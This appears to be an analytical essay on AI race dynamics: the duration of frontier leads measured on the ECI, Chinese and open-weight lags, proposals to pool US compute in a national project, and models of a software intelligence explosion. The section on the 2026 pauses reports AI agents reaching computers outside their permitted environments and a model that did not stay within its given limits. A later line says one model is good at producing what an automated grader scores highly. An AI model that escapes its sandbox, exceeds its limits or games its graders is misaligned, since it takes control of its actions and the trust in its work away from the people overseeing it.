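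The company that closed the gap was founded by people who had left OpenAI in 2021, several of whom had worked on GPT-3. Others took longer. Epoch AI compared Chinese and US models and found that the first Chinese model to pass GPT-4 on the ECI appeared in May 2024, fourteen months after GPT-4. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* uses a different set of tests and finds that no open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) matched GPT-4 until the largest version of Llama 3 in July 2024. Meta used more compute on that model than OpenAI had on GPT-4.

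By the end of 2024, a follower no longer needed as much compute to match GPT-4. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 133 on the ECI, compared with GPT-4's 126, and used less than a sixth of the training compute. Better algorithms, many of them public by then, had eroded an advantage that had seemed to depend on hardware.

OpenAI kept GPT-4's design secret, while DeepMind published AlphaFold 2 in full after eight months. Secrecy may have helped OpenAI stay ahead longer than DeepMind did, but OpenAI's rivals also had to assemble the chips for a far larger training run, so the two cases don't show how much of the difference was due to secrecy.

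### Seventeen leaders in 28 months

Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took first place on the ECI, and the median one stayed there for about seven weeks. The lead passed between companies less often, because a company often overtook its own model. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until OpenAI's o1 replaced it and led for another 98, which kept the company in front for more than six months. The release dates and scores in Epoch's tables imply that OpenAI also led with four successive models from April 2025 until Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November.

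Some changes of leader were also too small to mean much. Epoch records a new leader after any increase in the top estimated score, even one well within the margin of error. It says several tenures would be moderately longer if it counted only clear improvements.

Equally good developers that release at different times should replace each other in first place often. Suppose two companies each improve by 14 ECI points a year and release a model every six months, three months after the other. Every new model beats the other company's latest by 3.5 points. First place changes hands every three months, and on each release day the newcomer looks three months ahead, although neither company is really ahead.

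### Turning points into months

The usual conversion from a gap in scores to a gap in time is

lead in years = difference in score ÷ points the frontier gains per year.

Epoch AI finds that the frontier, meaning the best score so far, has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. That month, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Models without this feature improved by about 6 points a year. A two-point lead therefore equals four months of progress at the slower rate and seven weeks at the faster one.

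In September 2026 the top two companies were two points apart. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Astra 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164, which puts Astra about seven weeks ahead. Epoch adjusts its estimates as results come in, and by November it had Astra at 169. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, use a new method to estimate the chance that one model is more capable than another. They put the chance at 99 per cent for Astra over Fable 5.1, but only 72 per cent for Astra over Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released in late September.

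On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174. At 14 points a year, its five-point lead was worth a little over four months of ordinary progress, and the score was also above the trend. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched it before the end of the month. The size of a lead in months of ordinary progress doesn't show how soon a rival will close it, because the rival may have its next model nearly ready.

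Which model leads also depends on the test. In September, by Lee's figures, Astra led Fable 5.1 in mathematics but trailed it in software engineering, 164 to 167. Two months later GPT-6.2 Astra led a new benchmark of professional work, although *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) calls it bad at software engineering. Fable 5.2 led another combined index, from the firm Artificial Analysis, with 65 points at its most expensive setting. One setting lower, the leading models all tied at 62, according to Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Part of Fable 5.2's lead came from spending more on each answer, which a competitor can also do.

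### Open-weight and Chinese models

The gap between the leaders and the rest of the field is larger and steadier. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight model trailed the best closed one by an average of 8 points. Epoch estimates this lag at four months, compared with the three months it found for 2023 to October 2025.

The conversion above would give nearly seven months for 8 points. The main reason for the difference is that Epoch measures the lag from the most recent leader that was not clearly better than today's open-weight model. It resamples the benchmark results many times and counts the open-weight model as having caught up if that model wins in at least 5 per cent of the samples. If the open-weight model must instead have the higher estimated score, the average lag is six months.

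For example, on 20 April 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that scored 151.6. The frontier had passed that score five months earlier, when Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5. Three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. Kimi's gap to the frontier grew from 6 points to nearly 8, but its lag in time was still five months.

Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the gap between Chinese and American models is similar to the gap between open-weight and closed models. Epoch found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to about the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

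The estimates varied during 2026 but ended close to that average. In July, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported that analysts thought Moonshot's new model could narrow the gap within weeks. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the state-run China Daily, put the performance gap at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited an Epoch estimate that GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.AI, was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and warned that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months. In December, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* put the lag at six and a half months.

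A gap of 3 per cent and a gap of six months can both be true. On the ECI, 3 per cent of Astra's score is five points, or about four months. Time is the better unit for comparing countries, because percentages have no real meaning on this scale. Epoch set it by giving one model 130 and another 150, and could just as well have chosen 30 and 50.

| Comparison | Period | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| First rival to pass GPT-4 | March 2023 to February 2024 | 352 days (one case) |
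| Open-weight behind closed | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Open-weight behind closed | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Chinese behind American | 2023 to about the end of 2025 | 7 months |
| Chinese behind American | December 2026 | 6.5 months |

80,000 Hours also estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China. If so, that advantage currently gives American developers a lead of about half a year. This is far less than the lead the bomb builders got from their factories, presumably because Chinese developers can use so much of what American ones discover.

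### What public scores leave out

Public scores cover only models that outsiders can test, and a developer may have a better one that it hasn't released. In late 2026 OpenAI published figures on how well its models predict text, and an internal model did better than GPT-6.2 (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Anthropic also had a newer model than the one behind Fable 5.2, although Mowshowitz considers the two reasonably close in capability (*Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

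Unreleased models distort the comparison only if some developers hold theirs back for longer than others. If two companies each keep a model for three months before release, the gap between their public models is the same as the gap between their private ones. GPT-4's seven months of testing would have hidden part of OpenAI's lead if its rivals were waiting less time to release their models. The distortion could become much larger if one laboratory stopped selling its best models and used them only for its own research.

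Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests, which raises scores more than it raises ability. This makes the leader's lead look too large if the leader does it more than its rivals, and too small if the followers do it more. Epoch suspects that developers of open-weight models, which are among the followers, do it more, because those models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private. Its estimate of four months may therefore be too low, because of this tuning as well as unreleased models.

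A company could also lead every public index by months and still have little advantage on the work customers need done, because high scores can overstate practical gains. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an automated grader will score highly, which may not be what the user wanted.

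### How followers keep up

AlphaFold's rivals got close before DeepMind had published the details of its method, which would have made it easier to copy. OpenAI's reasoning models are a harder test of whether rivals can catch up. OpenAI showed that the method worked when it released o1-preview in September 2024, but it hid the model's full reasoning from users and did not explain how it had trained the model. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, the first really capable open-weight reasoning model, though R1 did not fully catch up. DeepSeek also published its training method, so everyone else could use it.

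Staff carry ideas between companies, as OpenAI's former employees did when they founded Anthropic. Between China and America, researchers move mostly to America. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites a study of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much and have less compute for experiments. Some well-known researchers have gone back, including Moonshot's chief executive, but they can't be the main reason China stays within seven months.

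Leading companies also buy from the same suppliers. Nvidia sells to nearly all of them, and Google rents out its own AI chips, including to its competitor Anthropic. A new generation of chips therefore reaches several rivals at about the same time. Chinese developers are the main exception, because American export controls keep the best chips out of China, but these developers have been able to rent such chips in data centres abroad.

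A follower can learn from a leader's product too. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This saves much of the work of finding out what good answers look like, but a developer that relied on it alone would struggle to overtake the model it was copying. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a November 2026 Reuters report in The Business Times, relays Anthropic's claim that it had detected nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models linked to suspected distillation by Chinese developers. Moonshot denies that distillation explains the performance of Kimi K3 and credits its own changes to the model's design.

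American companies have since made distillation harder, and on 19 November a new rule restricted Chinese access to American chips in overseas data centres. Unnamed sources told Reuters that the defences against distillation had helped delay Z.AI's next flagship model. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to stretch from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad.

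If the gap now widens, that will be the best evidence so far of how much followers depend on leaders. It will be hard to tell which measure caused it, because the two took effect within months of each other. Companies that miss a deadline also have a reason to blame someone else.

### The pauses of 2026

A leading project's own AI systems can also slow it down. In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents in which AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had reached computers outside the environments they were meant to work in. Both companies stopped some work to improve security.

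In August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned run, in which a model would practise tasks and learn from its successes, stayed on hold until 28 August. At the end of that month, Anthropic reported that it had suspended its riskier training exercises for several weeks and stopped outside tests of its models' hacking ability.

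OpenAI's September pause is harder to express in weeks because OpenAI set no end date, saying only that it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards. The pause followed another incident on the 20th and covered work in which the most capable models used tools. OpenAI also dropped the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within the limits it had been given. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so customers waited two to eight weeks longer than OpenAI had intended for a better model.

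Delays of this length matter when the top companies are about seven weeks apart. Even so, OpenAI held first place on the ECI for 67 days, longer than the median, from Astra's release on 3 September until Fable 5.2 appeared. It might have kept the lead longer with GPT-6.1. But Anthropic had lost time too, so the pauses probably changed the gap between the two companies by less than either lost.

A faster model is of limited use to a laboratory that can't leave it running. The more research a laboratory hands over to AI agents, the more work has to stop if it no longer trusts them. A rival with weaker but more reliable systems could catch up in the meantime.

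The American lead over China left more room to slow down. Qian quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states. A two-week pause would use up about 7 per cent of the six-and-a-half-month lead if Chinese developers kept working at full speed. It would use up less if they rely on copying American models, because the pause would leave them less to copy.

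## How much could one concentrated AI programme gain?

American developers have far more computing power than Chinese ones, but it is divided among competing companies. In July 2025, Berg and Ho asked what a government project could do if it pooled the private sector's AI chips and spent 0.8 per cent of GDP a year, NASA's share at the height of the Apollo programme. They estimated that it could complete a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, roughly 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4 took and 500 times as much as Grok 3, the largest run they knew of. They did not recommend or predict such a project.

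### From dollars to training compute

Berg and Ho reach their figure by two routes. The first works out how much calculation the budget would buy.

| Factor | Value |
|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $244 billion |
| Share left for hardware after other costs | 0.8 |
| Three years of purchases, with speed per dollar rising 30 per cent a year | 1 + 1.3 + 1.3² = 3.99 |
| Speed per dollar in the first year | 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP a second |
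| Gain from calculating with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers | 2 |
| Share of the chips' theoretical speed that training achieves | 0.4 |
| Length of the run | 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds |

Multiplied together, these give 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

The second route extrapolates the growth in Nvidia's sales to American customers. On that trend, the United States would own the equivalent of 27 million H100s (a standard Nvidia AI chip), at an average cost of about $230 billion a year. Berg and Ho calculate that these could do around 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. This looks a little high. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so on the first route's other assumptions 27 million of them would do 1.9 × 10²⁹, close to the headline figure.

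The compute used to train the largest models had been growing about fourfold a year. Starting from Grok 3, that trend reaches 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP by the end of 2027 and 2 × 10²⁹ in the second half of 2029. A project that used 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2027 would therefore use ten times as much compute as the trend predicts and be about 20 months early, roughly the two years that Berg and Ho give.

Hardly any of this gain comes from extra money, because American companies were already on course to buy the chips. The government contributes by putting those chips under one owner. Berg and Ho calculate that pooling alone would multiply the largest project's compute by four or five, or about a year's growth. The remaining factor of two presumably comes from giving a single run a larger share of the pool than a company would.

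The estimate doesn't account for other uses of the chips. If one run took the whole pool for 100 days, customers would have no AI services and researchers would have no chips for experiments during that time. Keeping the customer services running would make a fairly small difference to the run. If those services used a third of the chips, the run would be a third smaller, which three and a half months of growth in compute would make up.

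### Enough electricity?

Berg and Ho think the chips would need 7.4 gigawatts (GW), more than New York City uses on average. An H100 with its share of the server draws about 1.3 kilowatts, and cooling and other overheads add a tenth, so 27 million of them would need about 38 GW. Berg and Ho roughly halve this because newer chips do more work per watt. They then multiply by 0.4, because training achieves only 40 per cent of the chips' theoretical speed:

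38 GW ÷ 2 × 0.4 ≈ 7.5 GW.

The last step is doubtful because a chip running at 40 per cent of its theoretical speed spends much of its time waiting for data, and it still draws a good deal of power while it waits. Without that step, the project would need about 18.5 GW. The true figure is probably between the two estimates.

The difference between 7.4 GW and 18.5 GW affects whether the plan is practical. American power companies were planning 8.8 GW of new gas-fired capacity for 2027, which would cover the lower figure but less than half of the higher one. Berg and Ho also suggest enlarging a data centre site at Abilene, Texas, and requisitioning electricity from nearby power stations. Raising the site's planned 3.4 GW to 7.4 GW would take less than 3 per cent of the state's generating capacity, while raising it to 18.5 GW would take about a tenth. Spreading the run over several sites would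 make it easier to power, but Berg and Ho chose a single site because it is the hardest case.

### Private spending passes the Apollo budget

According to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), at the end of October 2026 Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned capital spending of $720 to $740 billion for the year. That is about three times the Apollo budget, or 2.4 per cent of American GDP. Amazon's $220 billion alone is close to the sum Berg and Ho imagined a government spending.

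These totals cover much more than AI training, including warehouses, ordinary cloud computing, data centres abroad, and the chips that answer customers' requests. Anthropic gave a rare view of how an AI developer divides its compute when it filed to sell shares in October. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least 66 per cent of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went on training, research and internal use. Serving paying customers took at most 27 per cent. The four big companies run many other businesses, so training and research must take a smaller share of their spending. If that share is a third, their combined spending on training and research already matches the Apollo budget.

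Even a single laboratory's planned spending is approaching the scale of the Manhattan Project. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered everything. Matching the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would take $122 billion a year.

If a government added another $244 billion, the four companies' total would rise by a third. If everyone's compute rose in proportion, the gain would equal two and a half months of growth. If the whole sum went to one company with a budget like Amazon's, it would roughly double that company's spending, which equals about six months of growth.

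Pooling still offers more than either. SpaceX, which runs the Colossus data centres in Tennessee, planned to invest another $88 billion in 2026, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. All five companies together planned to spend about 3.7 times as much as Amazon. This ratio is a crude measure because Amazon rents out many of its chips to other developers, but it is close to Berg and Ho's factor of four or five.

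### What money can't hurry

Extra money buys extra compute only if manufacturers can make more chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced ones, and three companies make most of the fast memory used with them. If these suppliers are already at full capacity, a government that outbids Microsoft gets Microsoft's chips at a higher price, and the country as a whole gains no compute. Berg and Ho leave out such price effects. They also point out that a war over Taiwan, which might prompt a national project, could cut off the project's supply of chips.

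New computing capacity is also slow to arrive. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and still can't meet demand, according to Tom's Hardware. Microsoft cut its spending plan for 2026 by $5 billion because suppliers were late delivering capacity. A national project that placed its first orders in January 2027 would wait until 2028 for much of its hardware, but it could take over existing data centres much sooner.

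Connecting a data centre to the grid can also be an obstacle. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the federal energy regulator ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or reform their rules for connecting large users. A state could probably help most with power, because it can change those rules and put its own orders first.

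A government could also keep funding AI when investors will not. Spending of $207 billion in the third quarter of 2026 left three of the four big companies with negative cash flow, and the four lost $900 billion of market value in a day, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Bank of America still thinks capital spending by the largest data-centre owners could reach $1.16 trillion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. If investors instead forced the companies to cut back, the ordinary pace of progress would slow, and a state programme that kept spending could gain far more than it would today.

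### A year of compute is less than a year of progress

Berg and Ho measure their two years in compute, but AI also improves through better algorithms, which a merger of data centres does not speed up automatically. Suppose compute grows fourfold a year and better algorithms make each unit of it three times as useful, a figure chosen for illustration. Together they produce twelvefold growth a year. If a project multiplies its compute by m and algorithms improve at their usual speed, then

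months of progress gained = 12 × ln m ÷ ln 12,

where ln is the natural logarithm.

| What the government does | Largest project's compute rises by a factor of | Months of growth in compute | Months of overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds $244 billion, shared in proportion | 1.3 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Gives $244 billion to one company with Amazon's budget | 2.1 | 6 | 4 |
| Pools the existing chips | 4.5 | 13 | 7 |
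| Pools them and gives most to one run | 10 | 20 | 11 |

On these assumptions, the most ambitious version gains eleven months. At the recent rate of 14 ECI points a year, this is about 13 points, the same as the gap between Llama 2 and GPT-4. That would be a very large lead by today's standards, but little more than half the lead you would expect from the growth in compute.

Algorithms might improve faster if a merged project used its chips for experiments, though it could not use those chips for a record training run at the same time. The project would also pool its members' secrets. If five equal laboratories each keep their discoveries secret for six months, each lacks four fifths of what the group found in that time, or 4.8 months of discoveries. Each would get these at once in a merger. If algorithms contribute as much as in the example, this one-time gain is worth about two months of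 overall progress, and less if the laboratories had made many of the same discoveries.

Test runs would use up some of the time saved. Berg and Ho's project has to increase training compute about 500-fold in under three years, and developers who skip the intermediate sizes risk finding serious faults in the middle of the most expensive run. If the project increases compute tenfold at a time, and each step takes six months of preparation and a 100-day run, three steps would take 28 months. If each step overran by two months, the project would finish half a year late and lose a quarter of its two-year gain.

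### Why merge the laboratories?

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner favours a government AI project for reasons besides speed. He argues that private companies can't stop China from stealing their trained models, and that such a theft would erase their lead. He thinks a government project could vet its researchers, monitor them constantly, limit their freedom to leave and put guards around its data centres. He also objects to letting chief executives control what he expects to be the most powerful weapon in the world.

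His other argument is that a merged project could take the time to be careful. Companies that fear one another may each continue when they would all prefer to stop, whereas a single project could use part of its lead for safety. OpenAI's complaint that its pause in September hurt its competitive position suggests that the pressure to continue is real.

Aschenbrenner imagines a joint venture between the laboratories, the cloud companies and the government, with a relationship like the one the Pentagon has with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He does not expect literal nationalisation. He expects officials to be late and clumsy, as they were with the atomic bomb, but thinks they will act once the danger is obvious. His example is the spring of 2020, when Congress approved spending of more than 10 per cent of GDP within weeks of ignoring the pandemic. That shows how fast a frightened government can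 spend money, but emergency spending does not guarantee that rival research teams will work together.

### What a merger might lose

Hadshar and Davidson (2024), in *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, doubt that pooling efforts into a single project would speed up US AI development overall. They expect a single project to be more bureaucratic and less innovative, and think China might try to slow it down, for example by blockading Taiwan.

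A seven-month gain is easy to lose. If the companies needed seven months to combine their staff and code, the gain would be gone before the project started. If the merger went smoothly but made work 20 per cent slower, the project would lose 2.4 months a year and use up its gain in about three years. Research speed depends on thousands of small decisions about whom to hire, which results to trust and when to abandon a run, and teams with the same chips can differ greatly in how well they make these decisions. Today a badly run laboratory falls behind and a better one takes its place, but a monopoly could make mistakes for years before anyone noticed.

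The security case for a single project is less one-sided than Aschenbrenner suggests. Hadshar and Davidson agree that one project would have fewer systems to defend and more resources to defend them with. But it would be a more tempting target, so attacks might be more serious and start earlier, and a very large project would have more staff and buildings to watch. They see no reason in principle why the government couldn't protect several companies at once, or require them to protect themselves. If it can, the country could have most of the security Aschenbrenner wants without a merger.

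Hadshar and Davidson object to centralising mainly because it concentrates power. Aschenbrenner fears an executive with military power, while they fear a project with close government ties and no domestic competitors. With no rival to expose wrongdoing or sell similar systems to everyone else, a small group could use the project to seize control. The government could reduce the danger by letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them. But a government can repeal its own rules, and Hadshar and Davidson think competition between projects is harder to undo. Their best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good, though they are very uncertain.

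### A faster race with the same lead

A merger may not extend a country's lead, because rivals can merge their projects too. If the United States and China both pool their chips and each gains a year of compute, AGI arrives sooner but the American lead stays the same. China has far fewer chips, but the change in the lead depends on how much each country multiplies the compute of its own largest project. Hadshar and Davidson mention that China might centralise more efficiently, which would shrink the lead.

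A larger lead would leave more room to slow down at the most dangerous point. But Hadshar and Davidson warn that leaders who had justified the project to the public as a way to beat China might find it politically hard to stop and let China catch up.

Katzke and Futerman think a race could provoke rivals to sabotage or attack an AI project, which would be worse than starting a rival programme. They argue that superintelligence would give one country a decisive military advantage only if it improved military power very suddenly and undermined other countries' nuclear deterrents. Rivals could keep up with a gradual improvement, but if they expect a sudden one, they have a strong reason to act before the project succeeds. The United States probably could not hide the project, because a data centre that uses as much electricity as a large city is hard to conceal.

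Katzke and Futerman describe the choice countries face over whether to race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma. Each country prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each would do better to race whatever the other did. An agreement could therefore hold if each side could check that the other was keeping it. They think such checks are feasible because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and would not be part of the ordinary economy.

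That last claim is less plausible now. Anthropic runs its compute as a single pool for training, research and customers, so an inspector who found a huge data centre could not tell its purpose from the building or the chips. The rest of the argument covers only the most extreme case. A government that wanted a stronger economy, and did not expect AI to cancel out nuclear weapons, could pursue a lead of several months without giving anyone such a clear reason to attack.

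A project shared between governments would avoid some of this rivalry. Forethought, the research group that published Hadshar and Davidson's paper, explored the idea in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), but called most of the work unfinished and had no plans to continue it.

### What governments have done

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Two years later, the American government had started no such programme. Aschenbrenner expected the project to be under way by 2027 or 2028, so his forecast has not failed yet, but few of the steps he described have happened.

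The Genesis Mission's purpose is to help scientists use AI, though officials have compared it to the Manhattan Project. Its director, Darío Gil, said the ultimate goal is to double within a decade the productivity of the trillion dollars America spends on research each year, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. By November 2026 the mission had 297 projects. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026), in one project a company will use a detailed computer model to study how a fusion device will run, and in another the physics laboratory Fermilab will try to cut the design time for specialised chips from months to minutes.

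The Genesis Mission's funding is small by industry standards. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports commitments of more than $5 billion from federal agencies and $2.5 billion from companies, much of it in computing time and access to models. The total is about 1 per cent of what the four big technology companies planned to invest in 2026 alone. The White House asked for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, but both chambers of Congress rejected the request. A Senate committee proposed at most $468 million for Genesis work across three offices. Congress is therefore a long way from approving the equivalent of an Apollo programme every year.

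The administration's other new body, the Super Intelligence Force, advises and coordinates. President Trump announced it in October 2026, and it sits under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. It has 120 days to report on the risks of AI, standards for advanced models and the dangers of overregulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. It may also consider whether to require laboratories to tell the government about security breaches. Such a requirement would address a little of what worries Aschenbrenner while leaving the companies separate.

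China's AI Plus plan of August 2025 likewise focuses on spreading AI through industry and public services, which suits a country short of the best chips. The American government has done more to cause that shortage, through export controls, than to pool its own companies' compute. The controls may lengthen the American lead by slowing China, but they don't make AGI arrive sooner.

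## Could automating AI research let one project break away?

A project that can't get more chips, and doesn't want to merge with its rivals, might still pull ahead by having its AI systems do its research. Earlier technologies were much less useful for improving themselves. Computers have long helped engineers design better computers, but the engineers still came up with the ideas. An AI system that could do AI research would help build its own successor, which might do the research even better. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that once a machine could design better machines, there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

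MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, base their case on how fast the research workforce could grow. They estimate that human research effort is growing by less than 5 per cent a year worldwide, and that the total thinking done by AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast. AI's faster growth makes little difference while people do most of the research. But once AI does about as much research as people do, total research effort could start growing at close to the AI rate.

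More researchers do not guarantee ever faster progress, however, because the remaining discoveries also get harder to find.

### Each doubling faster than the last

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) compares these two forces in a simple model. In a software intelligence explosion, AI progress keeps accelerating because AI systems improve AI software, even without more hardware. Suppose one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, two researchers need three months, and if the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Each doubling takes longer than the last, so progress keeps slowing even though the workforce grows.

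If the second doubling takes only three papers, though, two researchers finish it in a month and a half. If the number of papers keeps rising by half with each doubling, every doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. In theory, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months, but progress would slow as the software approached the limits of what the chips could do.

Forethought uses a single number, r, for the returns to software research. It is how many times the software doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Each doubling of the software then takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last, but twice as many AI researchers are available to do it. So

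time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1).

If r is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last. The table assumes that the first takes a month.

| r | Days taken by the first five doublings | Improvement in software |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 | about 30-fold in ten months, then slower |
| 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | about 4,000-fold in a year |
| 3 | 30, 19, 12, 7.6, 4.8 | unlimited within three months, until physical limits intervene |

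Even if the acceleration from automating AI research fizzled out, progress would still be fast. Forethought thinks a 30-fold improvement in a year is roughly comparable to how quickly the best AI systems were already improving with the help of more and better chips.

The first doubling could take much longer than a month. The chips that train a leading model can then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and Forethought expects that number to reach many millions within a few years. But the first AI systems able to do all the research might need thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought. In that case, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

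### Is r above 1?

Economists can estimate r before AI takes over any research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the number of human researchers has grown. Epoch AI's central estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for chess programs to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Forethought raises these figures to allow for improvements they miss, such as better prompts and new abilities, and gets a range of 1 to 4. The adjustment is largely guesswork, and the evidence for image recognition is compatible with a fizzle.

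In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that r is about 1. They assume that the efficiency of algorithms and the researchers and chips devoted to improving them have both tripled each year. Other estimates they cite put the efficiency gain as high as tenfold a year, which would make r about 2. The best available data are therefore consistent with either an explosion or a fizzle.

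### Experiments need chips

Most of this evidence comes from years when researchers were also getting more computing power. With a fixed number of chips, they might have discovered much less. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. A million automated researchers sharing the old supply of chips could spend most of their time waiting for results.

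Suppose the speed of research depends equally on thinking and experiments, and grows with the square root of researchers × experiments. If the number of experiments is fixed, doubling the researchers makes research only 1.4 times as fast, and r must be above 2 for an explosion. Forethought makes much the same correction by judgement, lowering its range for r from 1–4 to 0.5–2.

Its main reply to the objection is that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If each doubling of the software halves that compute, the same chips can run twice as many experiments, and the threshold for r falls back to 1. AI researchers might also find bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, or learn from smaller ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute.

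But small experiments may miss the improvements that matter most. Cunningham and colleagues cite research which found that algorithms for training language models improved by 2.5 times a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 times at small scale. They illustrate the danger with an extreme case:

capability = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until the developer gets more chips, so a software explosion would stop almost at once. The historical pattern may be less ominous than this, because developers who expected more chips every year had good reason to look for methods that suited large runs.

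Training a new model also takes time, often months. Forethought expects this to delay an explosion rather than prevent it. If training became 30 times as efficient, a laboratory could train a model ten times larger in a third of the time.

AI may also speed up only some parts of the work, in which case the other parts limit the overall gain, as Amdahl's law describes. If AI cuts half of the training cost by a factor of 100, efficiency only about doubles, and the rapid progress ends unless AI can cut the other half as well. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where it can check results easily, as in much of programming and mathematics.

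### What a three-month lead would be worth

Suppose two projects follow the same path three months apart. If both speed up tenfold, they are still three months apart, but that gap now represents two and a half years of progress at the old pace. A three-month lead is 3.5 points at the recent rate of 14 ECI points a year, and 35 points at ten times that rate. That is slightly more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released three years apart.

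MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century after 1925 compressed into ten years. In this timeline, the Manhattan Project starts in October 1926 and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. A rival three months behind would be starting its own project at about the time the leader used the bomb.

In Forethought's model the pace keeps changing, so the leader's advantage depends on r as well. The next table assumes that both projects have the same number of chips, share nothing, and take a month to complete their first doubling, but the follower automates its research three months after the leader.

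| r | Leader's advantage in software when the follower automates | Three months later |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5 times | 2.6 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 8 times |
| 1.2 | 11 times | 55 times |

If r is 0.7, the leader has a large advantage for a few months and then loses most of it, although its lead in clock time never changes. If r is 3, the leader reaches the physical limits before the follower has automated anything. A fairly small difference in r, well within the uncertainty of the estimates, determines whether the leader's advantage is temporary or overwhelming.

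The leader still has only three months to use its advantage. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people and institutions would not speed up along with the technology. They compare a tenfold acceleration to everyone being awake for an hour and forty minutes a day. Drug trials and large physics experiments would also speed up less than mathematics or software.

### When could a follower catch up?

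A follower that steals the leader's latest model gets both the leader's product and its automated research workforce. When progress is very rapid, one theft could close a gap that would have taken years of work at the old pace.

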